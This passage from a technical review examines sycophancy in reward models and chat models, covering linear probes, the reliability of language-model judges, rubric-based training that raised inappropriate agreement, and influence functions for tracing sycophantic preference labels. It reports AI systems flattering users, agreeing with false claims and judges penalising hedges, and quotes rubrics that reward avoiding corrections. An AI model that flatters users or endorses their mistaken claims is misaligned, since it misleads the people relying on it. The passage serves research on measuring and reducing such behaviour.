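| Probe | Difference of means | Trained classifier |
| Non-sycophantic examples | Disagreement with the user | Include agreement with a user who is right |
| Activations | Last layer, last token | Layer 16, at the chosen option or averaged over the answer |
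| Correction | Removes a direction | Subtracts a score |
| Test | Choosing the right answer to a question | Tone of comments on poems |
| Cost to warranted agreement | Measured, and large | Not measured |

Fully removing a direction can at most stop the reward from responding to it, but subtracting a score can push the reward against it, even in a model like Starling-RM whose reward did not encourage the behavior. This penalty may also do more harm, and Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off between control and performance to later work. Their result shows that a probe can steer comments away from the user's taste, but not whether the corrected reward would still favour agreeing with a user who is right about a fact.

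The poem test may also be easier. Its sycophantic comments praised poems the user liked or criticised ones the user disliked, while the other comments were more neutral. A probe could therefore do well by detecting strong praise or criticism, regardless of whether it was deserved.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tried something between the two approaches. They edited the weights w of a reward model along directions for length, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and other attributes, choosing which edits to apply to each dataset. They then trained two small assistants on the original and edited rewards, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored the answers for sycophancy. Training on the original reward raised the score from 0.06 in both assistants to 0.08 in one and 0.11 in the other, while training on the edited reward lowered it to 0.04 and 0.03. This is encouraging because the assistants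 were actually trained on the edited reward, but the scores were already low, and several edits acted together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the sycophancy direction.

### Wording and relations

Hedging may be close to linear because it is a matter of wording. The same phrase shifts the activations in roughly the same way whatever the question, and one direction can capture that shared shift. Research on chat models supports this idea. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) studied expressed uncertainty as a direction in three of them. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), strengthening 20 internal features linked to uncertainty in Qwen3-4B made its answers sound less certain, especially about improbable events.

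Sycophancy depends on the answer, the user's claim and the truth. Let a be 1 if the answer agrees with the user and −1 if it corrects him, and let t be 1 if his claim is true and −1 if it is false. Suppose the last step of a reward model sees only these two numbers and computes

r = w₁a + w₂t

The model prefers agreement when the user is right only if w₁ is positive, and prefers correction when the user is wrong only if w₁ is negative, so no choice of weights produces both preferences. The earlier layers must therefore also compute whether the answer is correct, which in this simple case is the product a × t.

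If agreement and correctness had separate directions, developers could remove agreement without affecting correctness. Fein and colleagues conclude from their failed correction that user agreement overlaps with useful signals in the activations. One possible reason is that users in the training data are often right, so training rarely requires the model to separate agreeing with them from being correct. Nobody has tested this explanation.

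Chat models represent warranted and sycophantic agreement differently, at least on easy questions. In Qwen3-30B, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for the two were almost identical in the early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (about 0.07), and partly realigned from layer 30. A probe on the last layer, such as the one Fein and colleagues used, might therefore miss a distinction that is clearer in the middle of the network. This evidence is only suggestive for reward models, because Vennemeyer and colleagues studied chat models, mostly on simple arithmetic and facts that the models knew.

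Other studies of chat models differ on how specific a sycophancy direction can be. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction computed as a difference of averages captured agreement in general. Steering a model away from that direction also reduced agreement with correct statements, by 30% on hard facts with neutrally worded prompts but only 3% with casual ones. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports cleaner linear features from examples that show increasing degrees of sycophancy instead of simple pairs.

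The examples used to build a direction affect how well it works. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared three directions for making a chat model give in when challenged. The most effective came from replies with an explicit concession added, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake". A probe built from such replies might mainly detect apologies and miss an assistant that quietly changes its answer.

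By this reasoning, a probe inside a reward model should work better for flattery than for factual agreement, because praise also depends largely on wording. Vennemeyer and colleagues could detect praise by layer 8, and the direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to those for both kinds of agreement throughout the network. They didn't try to separate deserved praise from undeserved praise, which would raise the same difficulty.

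## How reliable is a language model as the judge?

When an answer is clearly sycophantic or clearly not, a language-model judge agrees with careful human readers about as often as they agree with each other. It is less reliable on contested claims, where people also disagree. Each judge also tends to err in one direction, which varies from judge to judge. Most sycophancy labels in large datasets now come from language-model judges, so these errors carry over into findings based on those labels.

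### How the Meta grader compared with people

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their grader twice. In the first check, three authors marked whether each of 299 answers showed inappropriate agreement, without seeing the grader's labels. They then discussed the answers they disagreed on, and each chose a final label. The grader matched the majority label on 275 of the 299 answers, or 92%.

| | Majority: inappropriate agreement | Majority: no inappropriate agreement |
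|---|---|---|
| Grader flagged the answer | 131 | 24 |
| Grader did not flag it | 0 | 144 |

The grader flagged every answer that the majority had marked. Its only errors were 24 answers that it flagged and the majority did not, so it applies a somewhat broader definition of sycophancy than the authors do.

The second check used 99 answers from a bank of 126 hand-picked cases. The other 27 served as examples in the grader's prompt. Five people with experience interpreting behaviour policies for AI systems labelled the answers and settled their disagreements with the authors. The grader matched their yes-or-no label on 92 of the 99 answers (92.9%). On 88, it also matched their view of whether the answer wrongly agreed, wrongly pushed back or did neither.

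In the first check, the people who labelled the answers had also written the definition, so the check shows that the grader applies their definition well but not that other readers would share it. The three authors agreed on 91% to 97% of answers, but only after discussion, so these figures don't show how often they would have agreed independently.

Both results also concern single answers, while the agreeability margin compares two. Most of the remaining errors in the second check were confusions between neighbouring steps of the seven-step scale, such as implicit and explicit validation. Such an error may not change whether an answer is flagged, but it can easily change which answer in a pair scores higher.

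### What a high agreement rate can hide

In the Community Alignment dataset, the two answers tie on about 70% of pairs, so a grader that called every pair a tie would match the Meta grader on about 70% of them without detecting any differences. A better grader that matched people on 85% of such pairs, including every tie, would be right on only half of the pairs that aren't ties, and those pairs determine the margin.

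Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own mix of labels:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the first check of the Meta grader, observed agreement was 92% and chance agreement was about 50%, so κ was 0.84. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their grader with two others on which answer was more validating, κ was only 0.29 to 0.41.

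Rare labels cause the same problem. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, compared its judge's labels with human labels on 73 answers, nine of which people considered sycophantic. The judge raised no false alarms but missed three of the nine, so it was right on 96% of the answers. A judge that never flagged anything would have been right on 88%.

An average can also hide errors that cluster in particular kinds of answer. The Meta grader agreed with the majority on 93.3% of the answers on which all three authors agreed, but on only 22 of the 28 on which they split (78.6%). With so few splits, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. Contested moral claims probably produce more split answers than factual ones, and some of the largest agreeability margins are for moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't report the grader's accuracy for each type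 of claim, so the overall 92% may overstate its accuracy in the cells of their breakdown that matter most.

Systematic errors matter more than random ones because they don't average out as more pairs are collected. In Chatbot Arena, the grader flagged preferred answers for inappropriate agreement 2 percentage points more often than rejected ones. Suppose a third of the answers in each group are sycophantic, but the grader wrongly flags 16% of the acceptable preferred answers and 13% of the acceptable rejected ones. That difference alone would produce the 2-point gap. Such a difference could arise if the grader over-flags warm answers and voters like warmth. The grader's overall false-alarm rate in the first check was 14%, so a 3-point difference between the groups is plausible.

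The margins kept their signs under both of the other graders, which offers some reassurance, but the absolute rates depend on the model. On the same answers from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the main grader flagged 42.1% for inappropriate agreement, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 32.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30.6%. The three graders used the same prompt and decision rules, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that language models may miss the same factual errors. Agreement between the graders is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with people.

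### Other judges, other mistakes

Two more studies compared their judges with human readers. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examines models that reason about images as well as text, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) re-examines a benchmark in which users challenge a model's answers. The table lists them with the Meta grader and the Gemini audit.

| Study | What the judge labelled | Answers | Agreement with people | κ, judge and people | κ, people with each other |
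|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Inappropriate agreement | 299 | 92.0% | 0.84 | 0.81 to 0.94, after discussion |
| *Talked Out of the Truth* | Whether the answer is sycophantic | 200 | 97.5% | 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.87 |
| *Talked Out of the Truth* | How the reasoning drifted | 51 | 64.7% | 0.48 | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| *Are You Sure You're Sure?* | One of three grades for correctness | 35 | 82.9% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
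| *The Granularity Gap* | Whether the answer is sycophantic | 73 | 95.9% | 0.78 | 0.52 |

In most rows the judge agreed with people better than people agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favors the judge, because it was compared with a majority or consensus, which is more consistent than any one reader. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, the judge also agreed closely with individual annotators on sycophantic answers, with a κ of 0.90 to 0.93. Judges and people both did worst on finer distinctions. The raters in the Gemini audit, who were not independent of its author, had a κ of just 0.21 when they scored the severity of sycophancy from 1 to 5, which is too inconsistent to show that a judge is accurate on that scale.

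The judges erred in different directions. The Meta grader flagged too much, and the Gemini audit's judge flagged too little. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, when the judge and the annotators disagreed, the judge had almost always marked an answer incorrect that the annotators had marked correct. The same correction wouldn't work for all three, so researchers have to check each judge on the kind of answer it will label.

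*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of language models as tutors, shows how much a second judge helps. The researchers read all 530 answers on which two judges disagreed and ruled that 520 were sycophantic. A rule that required both judges to call an answer sycophantic would have missed all 520. The researchers also read 100 randomly chosen answers on which the judges agreed, and overturned 10 that both had passed. Two judges can make the same mistake, and reviewing only their disagreements won't reveal it. The hard cases were replies that mixed reassurance, hedging and partial concession with correction, as a good tutor's reply often does.

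### Does anyone ask people what they perceive?

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* raises the more basic objection that none of the studies it reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. One study did employ crowdworkers, but they rated overall performance. The survey sorts the studies into five approaches: giving the model a description of the user, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading terms in a question, pairing an image with a false statement, and having another language model label the answers.

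They argue that this is a serious gap because "sycophancy" means behaviour meant to win human approval. Automated tests may miss some approval-seeking behaviour and may not identify what caused a model to change its answer. They also define sycophancy differently, which makes their results hard to compare. They recommend that researchers agree on a definition and develop ways to measure human perception. They suggest that studies that don't yet measure it use a narrower term, such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment".

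The recommendation fits flattery better than factual agreement. A user who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon won't find "Yes, you're right" sycophantic, so the facts are a better standard there than his perception. Human labels are still useful for factual claims, but they should come from people who know the answer. For praise and comfort, there is often no fact to check, so much of the available evidence is how an answer strikes people.

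Some studies later than those the survey covers have addressed the gap. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) developed a questionnaire in three studies in which people rated conversations about personal and moral topics. In a fourth study, three language models rated conversations with the questionnaire, and the effect sizes were very large (Cohen's d of 3.53 to 5.09), which suggests that the conversations were easy to tell apart. Each model rated each conversation only once, and the paper calls the result a proof of concept.

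Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested replies written at five levels of validation. People perceived the higher levels as more sycophantic. Language models ranked the levels in the same order but used the scale differently, which suggests that a model's ranking of clearly different replies is more trustworthy than its absolute scores. They also found that trust and perceived competence were highest at intermediate levels of validation and lower at both extremes, so people's trust in a reply is a poor substitute for their judgment of whether it is sycophantic.

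### Judges and hedged answers

Judges can also mistake a hedge for an error. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with a benchmark called EMBER, built from answers that people had already marked as right or wrong. GPT-4o inserted common hedges or strengtheners collected in a 2024 study by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, and human annotators corrected any awkward wording. Since the factual content stayed the same, a sound judge should give the same verdict.

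In one task, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and one answer to mark. In the other, it had to choose the correct answer from two without a reference. The table shows how often each of the five judges was right.

| Judge | Accepts a correct answer, plain | Accepts a correct answer, hedged | Picks the correct answer, both plain | Picks the correct answer, only that one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
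| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

The first two columns cover answers written by GPT-4. GPT-4o did well when choosing between two answers but rejected more than a quarter of the correct hedged answers, even when given the reference. Most judges also rejected wrong answers more often when they contained a hedge. Llama 3 8B rejected 46.8% of the plain wrong answers and 87.2% of the hedged wrong answers, so it was largely treating the hedge itself as an error.

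Like grading by word overlap, this bias can make uninformative hedges look well placed. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time whether or not it hedges. A judge with GPT-4o's error rates would mark 61% of the hedged answers and 78% of the plain ones as correct.

Human judges barely reacted to the hedges. Three annotators marked 100 plain answers with 87.3% accuracy, and three others marked the hedged versions with 87.0%. With such a small sample, a real drop of about five points could have gone unnoticed, so human accuracy may have fallen as much as Llama 3 70B's (3 points) but not as much as GPT-4o's (19 points). The result is compatible with the slight preference against hedges in human preference data, because these annotators had a reference answer and only had to say whether each answer was correct, while annotators of preference pairs say which answer they like better.

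The bias can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. GPT-4o's win rate fell to 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers alone. A developer relying on this judge would have a strong reason to train a model not to hedge.

Newer judges do better. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that compiled the list of hedges) tested 18 judges, including reward models, on pairs of answers that people had already compared. For one test, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each pair to make the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive. For another, it made the worse answer more sycophantic and removed any sycophancy from the better one. The researchers then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

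| Judge | Correct verdicts lost when the worse answer is more assertive | Correct verdicts lost when the worse answer is more sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 39.7% |
| Prometheus 7B, trained as a judge | 68.4% | 45.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-8B, a reward model | 6.3% | 13.7% |

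General-purpose models mostly resisted the rewording better than small models trained specifically to judge. But the measure counts correct verdicts that became wrong without counting wrong ones that became correct. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, so its accuracy fell by only about two points.

However, the researchers kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer. This filter removes pairs in which the rewriting changed which answer was better, as intended, but also pairs in which an assertive tone misled Gemini. The test on assertive wording kept 351 of 500 pairs. Strong judges may therefore be more vulnerable to confident wording than these results suggest.

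### What the rubric rewards

A judge's instructions can also introduce sycophancy. Some developers train assistants on scores from a language model that follows a written rubric, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics for likeable qualities would reward unwarranted agreement.

The researchers started with about 3,600 values that an earlier study had identified in real conversations between people and an AI assistant. Claude 4 Sonnet estimated how likely each value was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. For the 200 values that scored highest on a mix of risk and frequency, the model then predicted whether a judge who strongly prioritised the value would prefer a sycophantic answer or an appropriate one. From the highest-scoring values, the researchers chose 20 of different kinds, including empathy, supportiveness, courtesy and social harmony.

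Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value. The request did not mention sycophancy, but many of the rubrics reward it. The supportiveness rubric favours answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favours answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that prioritised its opposite. For supportiveness, the second rubric rewards honest, critical assessment.

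The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on each rubric. For every prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and an open model from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-120B, scored them from 1 to 5. The training method, GRPO, converts each score to a reward r between 0 and 1 and compares it with the other rewards in the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

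Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the judge's preference. An answer that scores 5 when the other seven score 4 gets the same advantage as if the others had scored 1. A rubric that slightly but consistently favours validation can therefore reinforce it as much as one that strongly favours it.

After 1,000 training steps, the Meta grader scored each model's replies to 3,328 test prompts.

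| Training rubric | Replies with inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasises the value (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral judge | 37.89% |
| Emphasises the opposite (average of 20) | 36.93% |

The difference between the two sets of rubrics is small, about 3 points, but for all 20 values the model trained on the value agreed inappropriately more often than the model trained on its opposite. If the rubrics had no effect, the chance of this would be about one in a million. The gap was still growing, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 points.

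The grader's tendency to over-flag matters less here because the grader scored every model in the same way, without being told which rubric was used to train each one. Over-flagging could still account for part of the gap if training on supportiveness made the replies warmer and the grader over-flags warm replies.

Several rubrics also discourage hedging. The responsiveness rubric asks for answers "without hedging, caveats, or unsolicited corrections", and the rubric for respecting the user's expertise asks for information presented confidently. The experiment didn't measure whether these rubrics made the models' confidence less accurate.

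The result is limited evidence about ordinary training because Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that they expected to produce the effect. The prompt for their second screening test also described how each value might cause sycophancy, which probably encouraged the model to find it. When they repeated the training with 20 randomly chosen values, the rubrics for self-expression and context-awareness increased inappropriate agreement, while those for realistic expectations, data responsibility and clinical precision reduced it. The wording helps explain the difference, since the data responsibility rubric penalises answers that confirm false information to please the user, while the context-awareness rubric rewards answers that fit the user's evident worldview.

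## How are the responsible examples found in training data?

Influence functions are the best-tested way to find the preference pairs that make a reward model sycophantic. They estimate how the model would change if one training pair counted slightly more. They pick out bad labels better than chance and better than several methods that need less compute, but most of the pairs they flag are false positives. No one seems to have traced a reward model's penalty for hedging back to individual labels.

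### The influence of a single pair

The direct way to measure what a preference pair does is to remove it, train the reward model again and compare the two models. With 15,000 pairs, that would take 15,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the result from one trained model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied it to reward models by giving each training pair d the score

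influence(d) = −∇L_val · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

Here ℓ(d) is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty for the pair, and its gradient ∇ℓ(d) gives how much the penalty would change with a slight increase in each model parameter. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training penalty curves around the trained model. Multiplying the pair's gradient by the inverse of H gives how far the pair would move the parameters. L_val is the penalty on a small validation set whose labels the researchers trust.

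A positive score means giving the pair more weight would raise the penalty on the validation set, so the pair is harmful by that standard, while a negative score means the pair helps.

An invented reward model with one parameter, w, shows the calculation. The parameter is the extra reward that the model gives to any agreeing answer over any correcting one. The model trains on 100 pairs, each with one agreeing and one correcting answer. Annotators chose the agreeing answer in 60 of them, so the best fit gives agreement a 60% chance of winning. At that fit, the slope of the penalty with respect to w is −0.4 for a pair labelled in favour of agreement and +0.6 for a pair labelled in favour of correction, and the curvature is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The validation set is a single pair in which the user is wrong and the trusted label favours the correction, so its slope is +0.6.

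- Influence of a pair labelled for agreement: −0.6 × (−0.4) / 0.24 = +1.0
- Influence of a pair labelled for correction: −0.6 × 0.6 / 0.24 = −1.5

Each pair is a hundredth of the training data, so counting one of the agreement pairs twice should raise the validation penalty by about 0.01. Refitting the model with agreement chosen in 61 of 101 pairs does raise it, from 0.916 to 0.926.

### Why the validation set matters so much

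If the validation pair is instead one in which the user is right and the trusted label prefers agreement, its slope is −0.4. The pairs labelled for agreement then score −0.67, and the pairs labelled for correction score +1.0. The training data are the same, but the other group now looks harmful.

Min and colleagues found the same reversal in practice when they tested for length bias. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and changed 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer answer. With a validation set of 2,629 pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred, the influence scores separated the changed labels from the others with an AUC of 0.800. With 3,492 pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, the AUC was 0.202. Reversing the second ranking would give 0.798, so the scores contained nearly the same information both times, and the validation set determined whether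 the changed labels tended to rank high or low.

Validation pairs also have to resemble the training data. When the researchers built a set of short preferred answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with more varied questions and answers from a newer model, the AUC on HH-RLHF fell to 0.620. The new set had only 145 pairs, but its size doesn't explain the drop, because performance levelled off at about 50 pairs for length and about 100 for sycophancy.

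Experts can label a set this small by hand, but any quirk in those 100 pairs carries over to the ranking of the whole dataset.

### Making the calculation affordable

The reward model in these experiments was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Min and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, about 42 million, but the Hessian for those would still have nearly two quadrillion entries. They used an existing approximation, DataInf, for its inverse:

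H⁻¹ ≈ (1/(nλ)) · Σ ( I − v vᵀ / (λ + vᵀv) )

The sum runs over the n training pairs, v is the gradient for one pair, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive constant. This formula avoids building or inverting the Hessian because it reduces the influence score to dot products between gradients.

Storing the gradients is the next problem. Each takes up 160 megabytes, so 100,000 pairs would need 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compress every gradient in the same way:

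1. Shuffle its 42 million numbers into a fixed random order.
2. Multiply each number by +1 or −1, chosen at random once and then reused for every gradient.
3. Divide the list into 65,536 equal bins and add up the numbers in each.

This reduces a gradient to 256 kilobytes and the whole collection to 24.4 gigabytes, while approximately preserving dot products. In the dot product of two compressed gradients, each number in one gradient is multiplied by the number from the same position in the other. Both carry the same random sign, so the signs cancel. Each number is also multiplied by numbers from other positions that landed in the same bin, but those products have random signs and largely cancel out over the whole list.

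In the sycophancy test, the compressed scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the uncompressed ones, and the AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.711. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours and scoring them took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for the whole calculation without compression. The time saved is especially useful because results depend heavily on the validation set, and a researcher with stored gradients can try a different set in minutes.

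Exact influence scores are infeasible to compute for a model of this size, so the researchers judged their approximation by whether it found labels they had changed themselves.

### Planted sycophantic labels

For the sycophancy test, Min and colleagues used 15,000 pairs from the part of the HH-RLHF helpfulness data whose answers came from later, more heavily trained assistants. Each answer's sycophancy score was the average of ratings from 1 to 5 by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers reversed the label when the preferred answer scored lower than the rejected one, but by less than 1.5 points. This affected about 626 pairs (4.17%). The validation set was 171 separate pairs in which the preferred answer had the lower sycophancy score.

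They then trained a reward model on the altered data and compared several ways of finding the reversed labels. The third column below shows how many unaltered pairs each method does not flag when its threshold is set to catch 80% of the reversed ones. The last column follows from that figure and the 4.17% rate.

| Method | AUC | Unaltered pairs left alone | Share of flagged pairs that were reversed |
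|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.711 | 48.9% | 6.4% |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.585 | 29.7% | 4.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.560 | 23.7% | 4.4% |
| Entropy of the reward model's prediction | 0.533 | 27.8% | 4.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.533 | 23.0% | 4.3% |

Confidence and entropy both use the probability that the reward model gives to the label, on the theory that a surprising or uncertain label is more likely to be wrong. These methods can miss reversed labels because the model has already trained on them and may have learned to predict them.

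The distance methods used the reward model's own activations rather than text embeddings. Min and colleagues joined the activations for the preferred and rejected answers into one list, so reversing a label swaps the two halves. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from a training pair to the tenth-closest validation pair. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the training pair lies from the average validation pair, allowing for how the activations normally vary. Min and colleagues tried all 32 layers of the model and reported the one that best identified the reversed labels, which favours these methods.

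They still did little better than guessing. A pair about baking is far from validation pairs about politics whichever answer the annotator chose, so differences in topic outweigh the label, much as they do in embedding scores. The Mahalanobis method was also limited because 171 pairs are far too few to estimate how the 8,192 numbers in each joined list vary together.

Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to choose the more helpful and honest answer in each pair, after showing them three examples in which the less sycophantic answer was the right choice. At the same false-alarm rate, the influence function caught 14.8% more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o and 11.9% more than Gemini. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't help. Both judges are from 2024 and were asked about helpfulness, so a current model asked directly about sycophancy might well do better.

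The procedure for planting labels makes the 0.711 hard to interpret. A reversed label favours the more sycophantic answer, but it also contradicts the original annotator's preference, so a method could find it as an ordinary labelling mistake without detecting sycophancy, which would make the test too easy. On the other hand, the sycophancy scores are noisy. On 100 answers, the models' scores correlated at 0.56 with those of two researchers, whose scores correlated at 0.62 with each other. A gap of less than 1.5 points may often reflect no real difference, and no method could be expected to detect it.

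### What the flagged pairs contain

To catch 80% of the reversed labels, a developer would have to flag about 7,850 of the 15,000 pairs, of which about 500 would be reversed. Someone checking the flagged pairs by hand would read about 16 for each reversed label, compared with 24 if they picked pairs at random. Reversed labels are more concentrated near the top of the list. Average precision, which averages the share of correct flags as the threshold moves down the list, was 0.121, about three times the 0.042 expected from a random order.

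Some of the false alarms may be bad labels that were in HH-RLHF from the start. To check, Min and colleagues trained reward models on the original labels and took the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence scores. Four people, two of them authors, compared the answers in each pair without seeing the labels and chose the more helpful and honest answer or declared a tie.

| Validation set | Pairs | Disagreed with the label | Agreed with it | Tie |
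|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short preferred answers | Top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Short preferred answers | Random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Less sycophantic preferred answers | Top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Less sycophantic preferred answers | Random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The paper's introduction highlights the figure of 47, which comes from the length test. The sycophancy test found more disputed labels, but this was only 1.7 times the random rate, compared with 3.6 times for the length test, because people disputed a third of the labels even in a random sample from this part of HH-RLHF. A label that one careful reader rejects may simply reflect a close call.

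The annotators also judged helpfulness and honesty, not sycophancy, so the 55 includes labels they disagreed with for any reason. The three examples the paper prints from this group mostly concern tone. In one, the user says he has checked the assistant's answer about which of two banks is older and thinks it is correct. The preferred reply thanks him effusively, while the rejected one is brief and polite but doesn't thank him. In another, the user remarks that "God bless" is still a good sentiment, and in the preferred reply the assistant says it personally agrees. In the third, a user corrects the assistant's outdated account of Myanmar's government, with evidence. In the preferred reply, the assistant apologises at length, condemns the coup and describes itself as a human rights organisation. All three are reasonable examples of an overdone reply, but none shows an annotator rewarding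 agreement with a false claim.

At the other end of the list are the pairs with the most helpful scores in the sycophancy test. In one of the top four, a user asks whether it's all right to leave the vanilla extract out of a basic chocolate cake. The preferred answer insists that vanilla is essential, while the rejected one says that leaving it out is fine. Most cooks would agree with the rejected answer, so training on more pairs like this would teach a reward model to favour unwarranted pushback.

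The cause is the scoring instructions behind the validation set, which cover whether an answer flatters the user or leans towards the user's opinion, but not whether the user is right. To test for sycophancy in the stricter sense, a validation set would need some pairs in which the user is mistaken and should be corrected, and others in which the user is right and the answer should agree.

### Correcting the labels

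To test whether changing the harmful pairs improves the reward model, Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the pairs with the most harmful scores, retrained the model and measured how often it chose the preferred answer in two validation sets. One was the set of 171 pairs, and the other was 150 pairs in which the preferred answer had the higher sycophancy score.

| Training data | Less sycophantic answer preferred (171) | More sycophantic answer preferred (150) | Both sets together |
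|---|---|---|---|
| With the planted labels | 55.6% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Top 2.09% reversed | 62.0% | 73.3% | 67.3% |
| Top 4.17% reversed | 62.0% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Top 6.26% reversed | 71.9% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Original labels, nothing planted | 62.6% | 74.0% | 67.9% |

Reversing the most labels gave a better result on the first set than the original data did. Min and colleagues suggest that this removed some biases already in HH-RLHF, as well as the planted ones. The survey makes that plausible, but part of the gain can be explained more simply by the use of the same 171 pairs both to choose which labels to reverse and to measure the improvement. A separate set of less sycophantic pairs would have given a fairer estimate.

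Accuracy on the second set fell from 74.0% to 68.0%, or nine fewer correct pairs. The scores aren't enough to judge whether this drop matters, because that depends on whether the more agreeable answers in those pairs were better.

Min and colleagues also tried using influence scores to advise the labellers. In a simulation, an expert, Alice, and a less skilled labeller, Bob, each judge answers by a weighted sum of scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice puts most weight on correctness and a negative weight on verbosity, while Bob puts a positive weight on verbosity. His labels match hers about 73% of the time. Bob labels 8,218 pairs from HelpSteer2 and Alice labels 432, which serve as the validation set.

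The researchers split Bob's pairs into a more harmful half and a more helpful half according to their influence scores. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the halves using the four scores, and used its weights as Bob's new weights. Agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, while the same procedure with the two distance methods reduced agreement. Fifty of Alice's pairs were enough for a reasonable result.

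The simulation assumes that Alice and Bob give every answer the same score for correctness and differ only in what they value. But an annotator who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may value correctness as much as Alice does and still choose the sycophantic answer. Changing her priorities won't correct this mistake, though the influence scores could still show which of her labels to check.

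### Searching without a trusted set

Developers may not know which biases to look for, and then they can't build a validation set. Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, consider this the normal situation. They measure how much removing a training example would hurt the model's prediction on that same example:

self-influence(d) = ∇ℓ(d) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

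A mislabelled example should have high self-influence, because the rest of the data doesn't support its label. But when most annotators prefer agreement, the pairs labelled for correction also score highly. In the one-parameter reward model, these pairs have a self-influence of 0.6² / 0.24, or 1.5, compared with 0.4² / 0.24, or 0.67, for the pairs labelled for agreement. A developer who deleted the high-scoring pairs as suspected mistakes would strengthen the bias towards agreement.

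Jung and colleagues want to find these examples so they can give them more weight. Their images contain misleading cues, such as backgrounds that usually go with particular bird species. Plain self-influence found the exceptions poorly, with a precision mostly below 25%, because the model had learned some of the real features and could still recognize a seagull in a desert. They got better results by using a model trained for only five passes through the data, which had learned the easy cue but not much else, and by adding a training penalty that increased its reliance on that cue. They then briefly retrained the biased model on the examples that scored among the top 100 in their class in all three separate runs.

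This method could also be applied to preference data to collect the pairs in which annotators resisted agreeing, but such pairs are much more common than the exceptions in the image data. In one of the image datasets, the exceptions made up between 0.5% and 5% of the examples. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, annotators chose the less validating answer about 41% of the time when the answers differed. Pairs from such a large group may score little higher than the rest.

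### Features that nobody chose in advance

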